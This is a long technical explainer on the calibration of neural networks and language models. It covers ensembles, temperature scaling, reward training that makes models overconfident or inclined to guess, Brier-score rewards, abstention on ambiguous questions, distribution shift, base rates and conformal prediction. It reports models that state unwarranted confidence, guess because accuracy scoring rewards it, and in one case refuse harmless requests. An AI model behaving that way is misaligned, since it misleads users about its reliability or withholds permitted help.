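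Averaging the predictions of several networks lowers confidence on inputs where they disagree. Suppose three networks give a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.10 for "cat". Their log losses are 0.01, 0.51 and 2.30, with a mean of 0.94. The average of the probabilities is 0.56, which has a log loss of 0.57. The log loss of the average is never higher than the mean log loss of the members, because log loss rises more and more steeply as the probability of the correct class falls. It can still be higher than the log loss of the best member. Averaging isn't guaranteed to improve accuracy, but it usually does when the networks make different mistakes. According to *Calibration Meets Reality*, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that ensembles improved both accuracy and calibration.

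The average confidence of an ensemble can't exceed the mean confidence of its members. This helps if the members are overconfident, but it can make the ensemble underconfident if they are already calibrated. For example, five networks with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.80 might form an ensemble with 84% accuracy and a confidence of 0.77. This may be why methods that each help alone can work badly together. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites a finding by Wen and colleagues that combining ensembles with data augmentation, which alters or mixes training images, can worsen calibration. Fitting a temperature to the ensemble's averaged output can correct the overall level of confidence.

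An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as one network, both to train and to use. It also can't recover information that is missing from all its training labels. If the majority-vote label for a kind of blurry animal is always "cat", every network will learn to predict "cat" confidently, and their averaged prediction will also be confident.

### Training methods compared with correction afterwards

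Temperature scaling is the natural benchmark for all these methods, because it is cheap and leaves accuracy unchanged. The table averages the ECEs that Bahavan and colleagues report for two ResNets on each of three image collections:

| Method | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 78.7% | 7.8% |
| Focal loss | 78.3% | 4.0% |
| Label smoothing | 79.7% | 3.8% |
| Label smoothing, adapted to each picture | 79.6% | 3.2% |
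| Margin-based smoothing | 79.7% | 2.8% |
| Margin-based smoothing, adapted to each picture | 79.6% | 2.3% |
| Log loss, then temperature scaling | 78.7% | 2.8% |

On average, temperature scaling matched or beat every method except the last adaptive one. It had the lowest ECE of all on CIFAR-100, but both margin-based methods did much better than it on CIFAR-10. The smoothing methods also raised accuracy by about one point, which temperature scaling cannot do. Part of that gain may come from the set-up, because the researchers ran the smoothing methods themselves but took the figures for ordinary log loss and focal loss from an earlier paper.

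Kalampalikis and colleagues made a similar comparison with a 101-layer ResNet. They also proposed a method that trains the network and its correction together, by updating the last layer with smaller steps than the rest. It requires no extra weights and no separate data for calibration:

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
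| Log loss | 90.5% | 0.64 | 65.0% | 2.98 |
| Label smoothing | 90.1% | 0.43 | 65.8% | 1.58 |
| Log loss, then temperature scaling | 90.5% | 0.38 | 65.0% | 1.78 |
| Smaller steps for the last layer | 89.9% | 0.38 | 70.5% | 1.08 |

The new method was clearly the best of these on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it matched the log loss of temperature scaling but was slightly less accurate. Matrix scaling after training achieved a lower log loss on CIFAR-10, 0.28, but failed to converge on CIFAR-100. The new method's large gain on CIFAR-100 may partly reflect a weak starting point. The much smaller ResNet-18 that Berta and colleagues trained reached 73% accuracy and a log loss of about 1.0 with ordinary log loss and temperature scaling, both better than the new method's results.

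A fair test should also apply temperature scaling to the networks trained with special losses. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues, who found that changing the loss improved calibration before temperature scaling but not after it. If that holds generally, a special loss is worth using mainly when it improves accuracy or when there are no held-out labels for fitting a temperature.

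Another advantage of correcting confidence after training is that it requires only the finished model's probabilities. In CalArena, the large benchmark of correction methods, Berta and colleagues found that smooth adjustments, such as temperature scaling, outperformed methods that sort predictions into bins. But no correction method can distinguish a clear image of a cat from one that people disagree about if the network gives both the same output. Training on soft labels from people can teach the network to give the two images different outputs, and temperature scaling can still adjust its confidence afterwards.

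## Language models: confidence before and after reward training

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is also a classifier. Its input is text, and its categories are the tokens that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and a model usually has tens of thousands of them. As in an image classifier, softmax gives every category a probability. A program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 100 tokens takes 100 classifications.

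Confidence in a token differs from confidence in an answer. A model that is about to name Canberra as the capital of Australia could start with "Canberra", "The" or "It", and splitting the probability among these openings doesn't make the answer less certain. Researchers therefore measure confidence in an answer in three ways:

- **Option probability.** The question comes with options A to D, and the confidence is the probability of the chosen letter.
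- **Agreement.** The model answers the same question many times. If 7 of 10 answers name Canberra, in whatever words, the confidence is 0.7.
- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks for a percentage, and the model writes one.

The three measures can give different values for the same question. A stated "90%" is a string of tokens, and nothing in the model's arithmetic makes it match the other two numbers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often withhold the token probabilities of their commercial models, which leaves outsiders with agreement and stated confidence. Token probabilities also mislead when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The written reasoning usually already points to one answer, so that answer's tokens get high probabilities even if the reasoning was shaky.

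### Why training on text favours calibration

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a huge collection of text. The loss is log loss, and the label is the token that came next. The same context recurs with different continuations. If "my favourite pet is my" continues with "dog" 600 times and "cat" 400 times, the loss is lowest when the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.4. Labelling by majority vote would have lost this disagreement by turning all 1,000 continuations into "dog". Pretraining also usually makes only one or a few passes over most of the text, so the network has less opportunity to memorise individual continuations.

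Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that log loss pushes a model towards a weak form of calibration. Suppose the texts to which the model gives more than some fixed probability make up 80% of what it generates but only 70% of real text. If their probabilities are multiplied by a factor s and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one, the slope of the log loss at s = 1 is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, so a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. The loss can therefore be at a minimum only when the two shares match. The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment, and it covers one threshold, whereas ECE covers the whole range of confidence.

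Experiments support a stronger claim. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measured agreement among repeated answers and found that pretrained models were well calibrated, including models with a billion weights or fewer. (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) attributes this to ordinary pretraining, and found little dependence on size.)

A calibrated model can still produce falsehoods. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model might give each of 365 dates the same probability. It still has to pick one, and the resulting sentence sounds as certain as one about Einstein's birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Comparing the answers reveals the uncertainty, but a user who asks once sees only a definite date.

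The same paper proves that some errors of this kind follow from pretraining even if the training text contains no false statements. The proof uses the language model as a yes-or-no classifier, which calls a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. When there are far more false statements than true ones, a calibrated model generates errors at a rate at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an equal mix of true and false statements. Birthdays are arbitrary facts, so no classifier can recognise one it has never seen, and the model must make errors on them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

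### How later training changes the probabilities

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it useful. They may train it to imitate good answers, which still uses log loss, or to produce answers that people prefer. Or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable.

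OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an early and much-cited example of how reward training can worsen calibration. Two plots compared the probabilities the model assigned to answers on multiple-choice questions with the share of those answers that were right. The points lay close to the diagonal, where the two values are equal, before reinforcement learning and much further from it afterwards.

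The released GPT-4 could still be fairly well calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on medical licensing questions, answers it gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for the earlier GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

A small calculation shows why reward can damage calibration. Suppose that, for questions of a certain kind, answer X is right 60% of the time and answer Y is right 40% of the time. A model that gives X with probability a, and Y otherwise, earns an average reward of

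0.6 × a + 0.4 × (1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2 × a

The average reward keeps rising until a reaches 1, whereas log loss would be lowest at a = 0.6. The model that earns the most reward therefore gives the same answer every time, and a user who measures confidence by how often repeated answers agree gets 100% for an answer that is right 60% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this concentration on single answers as a practical result of training for average reward.

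In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, the pretrained version of Mistral-7B and a version also trained to imitate good answers were both better calibrated than a third version that had gone through preference training as well. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the confidence of small pretrained models to correct that of finished models, without labelled answers. This cut ECE from 21.2% to 7.0% for GPT-4o, and from 25.2% to 5.4% for a Llama model that had gone through imitation and preference training. Corrections this large suggest that much of the error was general overconfidence, like the overconfidence that temperature scaling removes from image networks.

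But later training doesn't always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found a lower ECE in finished Qwen3 models than in their pretrained versions, at every size and with three ways of measuring confidence. Finished models follow instructions better, including an instruction to state a percentage, which could explain part of the improvement for stated confidence.

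### Stated confidence in models of 2025 and 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, word lookup (such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book) and facts that the models had no way to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One person also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The Brier score here is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

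| Test-taker | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the models scored higher, which is worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but the score also depends on accuracy. A model that was right 70% of the time and always stated 70% would be perfectly calibrated and still score 0.21. No perfectly calibrated model can score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 shows serious miscalibration.

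Not all recent models are overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. On the unknowable facts, the better models' stated confidence tended to be 25%, but their answers were right much more often than that.

A test with images points the same way. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models read values off pictures of charts and tables, using 34 questions that produced 102 scored answers per model:

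| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | +13.5 |

Only Gemini was clearly overconfident. Oddly, it got 92.6% of the two-step questions right but only 67.6% of the one-step ones, so a problem with answer format or grading may explain part of the gap. A model's average confidence can also be close to its accuracy even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Sánchez reports that in a harder test, with evidence scattered through a folder of financial documents, models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

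Small models can be far worse calibrated. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested Apple's on-device language model on 2,900 factual questions. The model's mean stated confidence was 98.8%, yet 68% of its answers were both wrong and stated with at least 80% confidence. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 47% of the time, which is about chance. Three other small models had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 54% and 65%.

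### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages them from expressing uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero.

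"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the incentive to guess can affect a model even if it never trains on the test questions.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If the penalty is L points and the chance of being right is p, a guess earns p − (1 − p) × L on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty must therefore be t ÷ (1 − t):

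| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Any penalty above one ninth of a point makes abstaining better than the 10% guess. Some human exams have used such penalties for years. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in every question and to add it to the main tests instead of creating separate tests for false statements. Evaluators can then vary t and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

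A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows the conflict in real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. When the questions included the scoring rules, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model.

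The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, then gave its first answer if it judged the two consistent and abstained otherwise. This reduced errors in all four models. It also reduced accuracy, because abstaining can remove a right answer but can't add one, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

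The argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model can guess and also say that its answer has a 25% chance of being right, as the better models did on the unknowable questions. Accuracy scoring doesn't take that stated probability into account, so it neither rewards nor penalizes an honest estimate.

Human preferences may also make models overconfident. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and preference training passes this bias on to the model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters favour answers that agree with them. Changing how tests are scored would not remove either bias.

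*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will give false output on some input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues, however, that false statements are avoidable because a model can abstain. The 2025 paper's example is a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise returns "I don't know". This program makes no errors but is of little use, so the practical question is how many right answers a model must give up to avoid wrong ones.

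*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides evidence that better incentives can improve calibration. It trained models to decline to answer when their confidence was low, and a model with 4 billion weights reached calibration comparable to that of leading models.

### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward itself. Their model gives an answer and a stated confidence q, and the reward is

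reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is a Brier score. A model that always states 100% gets 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which is the same as a penalty of 1 in the table above. It can do better by stating a lower confidence when it is unsure.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model earns the highest average reward, p², by stating a confidence q equal to p. For p = 0.6, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

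Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it would not work as the added term. If an answer has a 0.6 probability of being correct and the model honestly states that confidence, the average reward would be 0.6 − 0.67, or −0.07. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn exactly zero. Under the Brier version, the honest answer earns 0.36 on average, and the deliberate error still earns zero.

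The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other collections:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
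|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary reward training improved calibration on HotpotQA and worsened it on the other collections. The HotpotQA improvement came from higher accuracy, not from better confidence estimates. After this training, the ECE equalled the error rate on both kinds of test, and confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. A model that always stated 100% confidence would produce the same two results.

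Adding the Brier score lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and removed nearly all the calibration error there, without requiring a second model. On the other datasets, the ECE was still large, at 0.21. Damani and colleagues also note that the model could assign high confidence to several contradictory answers.

Part of the gain came from a prompt that told the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a percentage, but most came from the reward. The prompt alone reduced the ordinary model's HotpotQA ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

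Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. This doesn't contradict the proof, which describes the best possible outputs, not how training reaches them. Ma and colleagues separate the two objectives. On mathematics and coding, they report accuracy similar to that of an ordinary reward method and better calibration than the alternatives.

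Another obstacle is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. If the model always states 95% or 100% confidence, training can't reinforce an answer of 60%, even when 60% would earn more reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore first trains the model to use a wide range of percentages, and reports better calibration across 16 tests. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses agreement between answers instead of stated percentages. It rewards right answers for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same question, and wrong answers for disagreeing with them, so that agreement becomes a better guide to accuracy.

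### Ambiguous questions and abstention

All these methods assume that a grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. The question "Who played Annie?" has different right answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. If a model's ten answers include three different actresses, the low agreement could mean that the model hasn't learned the answer or that the question has several. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out errors that depend on what the user meant.

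Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models recognise ambiguous questions and act on that recognition. They gave ten models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA collection, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, models typically included an answer in more than 95% of responses. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

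These figures probably overstate the gap. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would identify 100% of the ambiguous ones. The prompt included an instruction to answer, which discourages asking for clarification. These models are also at least a generation older than those in the chart test, so the 5% may not hold for current models.

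Adding relevant passages from Wikipedia made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask for clarification. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, although the passages don't show which film the user meant.

The definition of abstention also affects the results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a response as proper abstention if it acknowledges the ambiguity and then answers each interpretation. Naming all three actresses with their films would qualify, and may help the user more than a question would. Su and Cardie classify responses as answering, refusing or asking, so they would presumably count the same response as an answer.

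Each chart in the image test has one right reading, so the test measures only whether a model reads a value correctly. It doesn't show whether a model would list both possibilities when a blurred animal could be a cat or a dog.

Models can also abstain too rarely or too often. Apple's on-device model confidently answered questions based on false premises but refused some harmless requests, so a higher refusal rate alone would not show better judgement.

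Su and Cardie attribute the shortage of clarifying questions to the rewards used in training. Their experiment didn't vary the rewards, but a simple calculation supports their explanation. Suppose the three films are equally likely and the grader gives one point only for the actress from the film the user meant. A model that names an actress scores a third of a point on average, while a model that asks which film the user means scores zero.

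## Trusting a confident prediction on unfamiliar data

A calibration test compares a network's confidence with its accuracy on one labelled dataset. People then use the network on other data, usually without labels, and have to decide whether predictions made with 0.9 confidence are still correct as often as they were in the test.

Good calibration on a test set can't guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar data. In the earlier example with daylight and night photographs, a network that was calibrated on an even mix became badly overconfident when most of the photographs were taken at night.

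Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was tested on and the data it is used on. The pictures can change, for example if a camera is out of focus. The mix of categories can also change, as when a clinic that sees mostly cats uses a network tested on equal numbers of cats and dogs. Either change can ruin a network's calibration even though its weights stay the same.

### The first large comparison

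Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of confidence estimates under distribution shift. They trained networks on one set of data and tested them on data that differed from it by increasing amounts. For photographs, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each, which produced 80 altered versions of both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the original labels remained valid and the researchers could measure accuracy and ECE on every version.

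They compared ordinary softmax confidence with temperature scaling and with several methods that average many predictions. These included an ensemble of ten networks and dropout, which makes each prediction with a different random set of units switched off. The table gives the ECE over the distorted versions. A quarter of the versions had an ECE at or above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
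|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling nearly matched the best method on the mildly distorted versions of CIFAR-10, but its ECE was eight times as high at the upper quartile as at the lower one. It still beat ordinary softmax throughout. Ensembles held up best under strong distortion, although their ECE also more than tripled on CIFAR-10. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come from having more weights in total.

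Methods that did well on one kind of data did not always do well on another. On MNIST digits rotated or moved sideways, the best method was stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of values for each weight instead of a single one. Although it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits, it had the best Brier score on heavily altered ones. But the researchers found it hard to get working on ImageNet, and it performed poorly on a large dataset about online advertisements.

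Those advertisements also produced the worst result for temperature scaling. The network predicted whether someone would click on an advertisement, and the researchers created a shift by replacing some of the entries describing the advertisement with random ones. The median ECE was 0.097 without temperature scaling and 0.113 with it. The difference is small, but temperature scaling was also worse at both quartiles and by the Brier score.

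### Why a temperature fitted on familiar data fails

Temperature scaling fits one number to the relationship between logits and accuracy on the held-out data. Distortion changes that relationship. In the following illustration, a network sorts pictures into two categories and has the same confidence on every picture of the same kind:

| Pictures | Accuracy | Confidence before scaling | Confidence with T = 1.77 | T that would match the accuracy |
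|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.77 |
| Blurred | 65% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 4.76 |

An engineer with only sharp pictures fits a temperature of 1.77, which makes the network perfectly calibrated on them. On blurred pictures, the same temperature reduces the overconfidence from 30 percentage points to 19. Removing the rest would take a temperature of 4.76, but the engineer can't calculate that without labelled blurred pictures. A temperature of 4.76 would also lower the confidence on sharp pictures to 0.69, so one temperature can't calibrate the network on both kinds.

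In this example, blurring lowers the network's confidence, as it often does in practice, but accuracy falls much further. The network would stay calibrated only if its confidence fell as much as its accuracy, and training on sharp pictures never tests whether it does.

A fitted temperature can even make matters worse, as it did for the advertisements. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.80 on familiar data and is right 85% of the time. The best temperature is about 0.80, which raises confidence. If the network has a confidence of 0.75 on shifted data and is right 70% of the time, the same temperature raises its confidence to 0.80 and doubles its overconfidence from 5 points to 10. This is one way a correction that works on familiar data can do harm elsewhere, though Ovadia and colleagues don't attribute their result to it.

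### Shift in current models

The networks in the 2019 comparison are small and old by current standards, but Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that calibration deteriorated less under shift in the newest image models than in earlier generations. The newer pretrained models in *Beyond Overconfidence* were mostly underconfident on familiar pictures and better calibrated on shifted ones. Corrections fitted on familiar data worked well on such data but became less reliable as the shift grew, and occasionally made calibration worse.

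Calibration can improve under shift partly by accident. If a model is 80% confident and right 90% of the time, it is underconfident by 10 points. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 76% and its confidence to 75%, the gap shrinks to one point because accuracy fell by 14 points and confidence by only 5. A further shift of the same kind would make the model overconfident.

Language models have the same problem when questions differ from those in their training data. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a Brier score in the reward, and it was far better calibrated on the collection it had trained on than on others. A developer who tested it only on that collection would have thought the problem was solved.

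### Base rates

Calibration can fail even if every picture looks just like the ones in the test. A calibrated probability depends on the category's base rate, which is its share of all the inputs, and that share may differ from the one in the test.

Suppose a company tests a gun detector on 2,000 images, half of which show a gun. The detector gives 100 of these images a confidence of 0.9, and 90 of those 100 show a gun, so it is calibrated at that level. The detector gives this score to 9% of the images with a gun and 1% of those without one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9, meaning the score is nine times as common among images with a gun as among those without.

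Now suppose a school uses the detector on a million images, of which one in a thousand shows a gun:

| | Images | Share with a score of 0.9 | Images with a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 1,000 | 9% | 90 |
| No gun | 999,000 | 1% | 9,990 |

Only 90 of the 10,080 images with this score show a gun, so the probability is about 0.9%, not 90%. Bayes' rule gives the same result by multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio. In the test, the odds were 1 to 1, and multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 1, or 90%. In the school, they are 1 to 999, and multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 999, or 0.9%. A probability of 90% in the school would require a likelihood ratio of about 9,000, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.9999 in the balanced test.

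If the base rate in use is known, an engineer can correct a two-category prediction by adding the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old odds to the margin. Here the adjustment is −6.9, which lowers the margin from 2.2 to −4.7 and the probability of a gun to 0.9%. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because dividing a positive margin by any temperature leaves it positive, which keeps the probability of a gun above one half.

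The correction assumes that only the proportion of gun images has changed, so 9% of gun images and 1% of other images still get this score. It also requires an estimate of the base rate, which is hard to get for something as rare as a gun in a school.

Even a very low false alarm rate can produce false alarms every day when a system checks many images. If 9,500 cameras each supplied one frame a second for eight hours a day, the system would check about 274 million frames daily. One false alarm per 100 million frames would mean nearly three false alarms a day.

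### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One safeguard is to calculate a second score for how familiar an input is and reject inputs that score too low. The engineer can set the cut-off without any unfamiliar examples, for instance at the value that would reject 5% of familiar inputs.

The simplest such score is the softmax confidence itself, but strange inputs can score highly on it. Another is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which keeps information that softmax discards. For example, softmax turns the logits 3, 1 and −1 into the same probabilities as −97, −99 and −101, but the first list gets a score of 3.1 and the second −96.9. Other methods measure how far the values in the network's last layers are from those of the training pictures, or how much several networks disagree.

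All these scores work only if unfamiliar inputs produce unusual values in the network. How often that happens depends on how strange the inputs are. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on ten newsgroup topics and then tested them on messages about ten other topics. Only ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the new topics than on the familiar ones. Most methods did better on text from an entirely different collection.

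Benchmark results for detectors also depend on the mix of inputs. If a detector rejects 95% of unfamiliar pictures and 5% of familiar ones, 95% of its rejections are correct in a benchmark with equal numbers of both. If only one picture in a thousand is unfamiliar, fewer than 2% of its rejections are correct, because it also rejects about 50 familiar pictures out of every thousand.

### Why no detector can catch every unfamiliar input

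The best way to detect unfamiliar inputs depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive, and nobody knows that in advance. Suppose a detector for a cat-dog network divides pictures into three types:

| Type of picture | Cats and dogs | Teapots | Wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole animal face | 90% | 0% | 92% |
| Part of an animal face | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| No face | 1% | 95% | 1% |

Rejecting pictures with no face rejects 95% of the teapots and only 1% of the cats and dogs, but it also misses 99% of the wolves. Rejecting pictures with whole faces would reject most of the wolves, along with 90% of the cats and dogs. Dividing the types more finely might separate wolves from dogs, but some other animal could then fall into the types that the detector accepts.

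A useful detector has to accept most familiar pictures. Unless it has a perfect rule for what counts as familiar, it will also accept some unfamiliar ones, and if a source produces only those, the detector will accept everything from it. An engineer can build a detector that rejects teapots, noise or sketches, but good results on these don't guarantee that it will reject other kinds of unfamiliar input.

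These detectors also cannot detect a changed base rate, but for a different reason. In the gun example, every image in the school looks like some image from the test, so a detector that examines one image at a time finds nothing unusual. Detecting the change in the mix would require comparing many images.

### Abstaining below a threshold

The system can also decline to answer when its confidence is too low and pass the input to a person. The right threshold depends on the penalties for answering wrongly and for declining, as it does in tests of language models that penalize wrong answers. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for declining, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 0.9.

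This rule assumes confidence is calibrated on the data in use. On familiar data, an answer with a calibrated confidence of 0.92 carries an average penalty of 0.8, slightly less than the penalty for declining. If a shift in the data lowers the accuracy of such answers to 70%, their average penalty rises to 3, three times the penalty for declining. The system still answers, because its confidence remains above the threshold.

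Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to sort DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, and the networks were right about 80% of the time. They then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes, for which every answer was bound to be wrong. Even ensembles, which did best, were right on less than 65% of the sequences they classified with confidence of at least 0.9, where a user might expect at least 90%. The figure depends on how many unknown sequences are in the mix.

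### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of categories instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right category. It works with any trained network, and it doesn't require the network to be calibrated. To get sets that contain the right category at least 90% of the time, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 labelled pictures that the network did not train on.
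2. For each one, calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the labelled category.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For each new picture, return every category whose score is at or below the cut-off.

With a cut-off of 0.85, the set includes every category with a probability of at least 0.15. If the probabilities for cat, dog and truck are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, the set is just cat. If they are 0.55, 0.43 and 0.02, the set is cat and dog, which is a more useful answer for an ambiguous picture than "cat" alone.

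The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 pictures (the 99 labelled ones and the new one) is equally likely. The new picture's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the right category. Ties can only raise this chance.

Distribution shift breaks the condition. If the new picture is blurred and the 99 others are sharp, its score will tend to rank near the top, and the set will miss the right category more than 10% of the time. If the picture shows a teapot and the only categories are cat, dog and truck, no set can contain the right one. The network might still give cat a probability of 0.998, and the user would then see a set containing only cat, which looks like certainty.

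The guarantee is also an average over all images. If one image in a thousand shows a gun, a program that always returns "no gun" includes the right answer 99.9% of the time and misses every gun. One remedy is a separate cut-off for each category, calculated from labelled examples of that category. The sets then include "gun" for at least 90% of gun images, however rare guns are, as long as the new gun images resemble the labelled ones. But the sets for many images without a gun may also include "gun".

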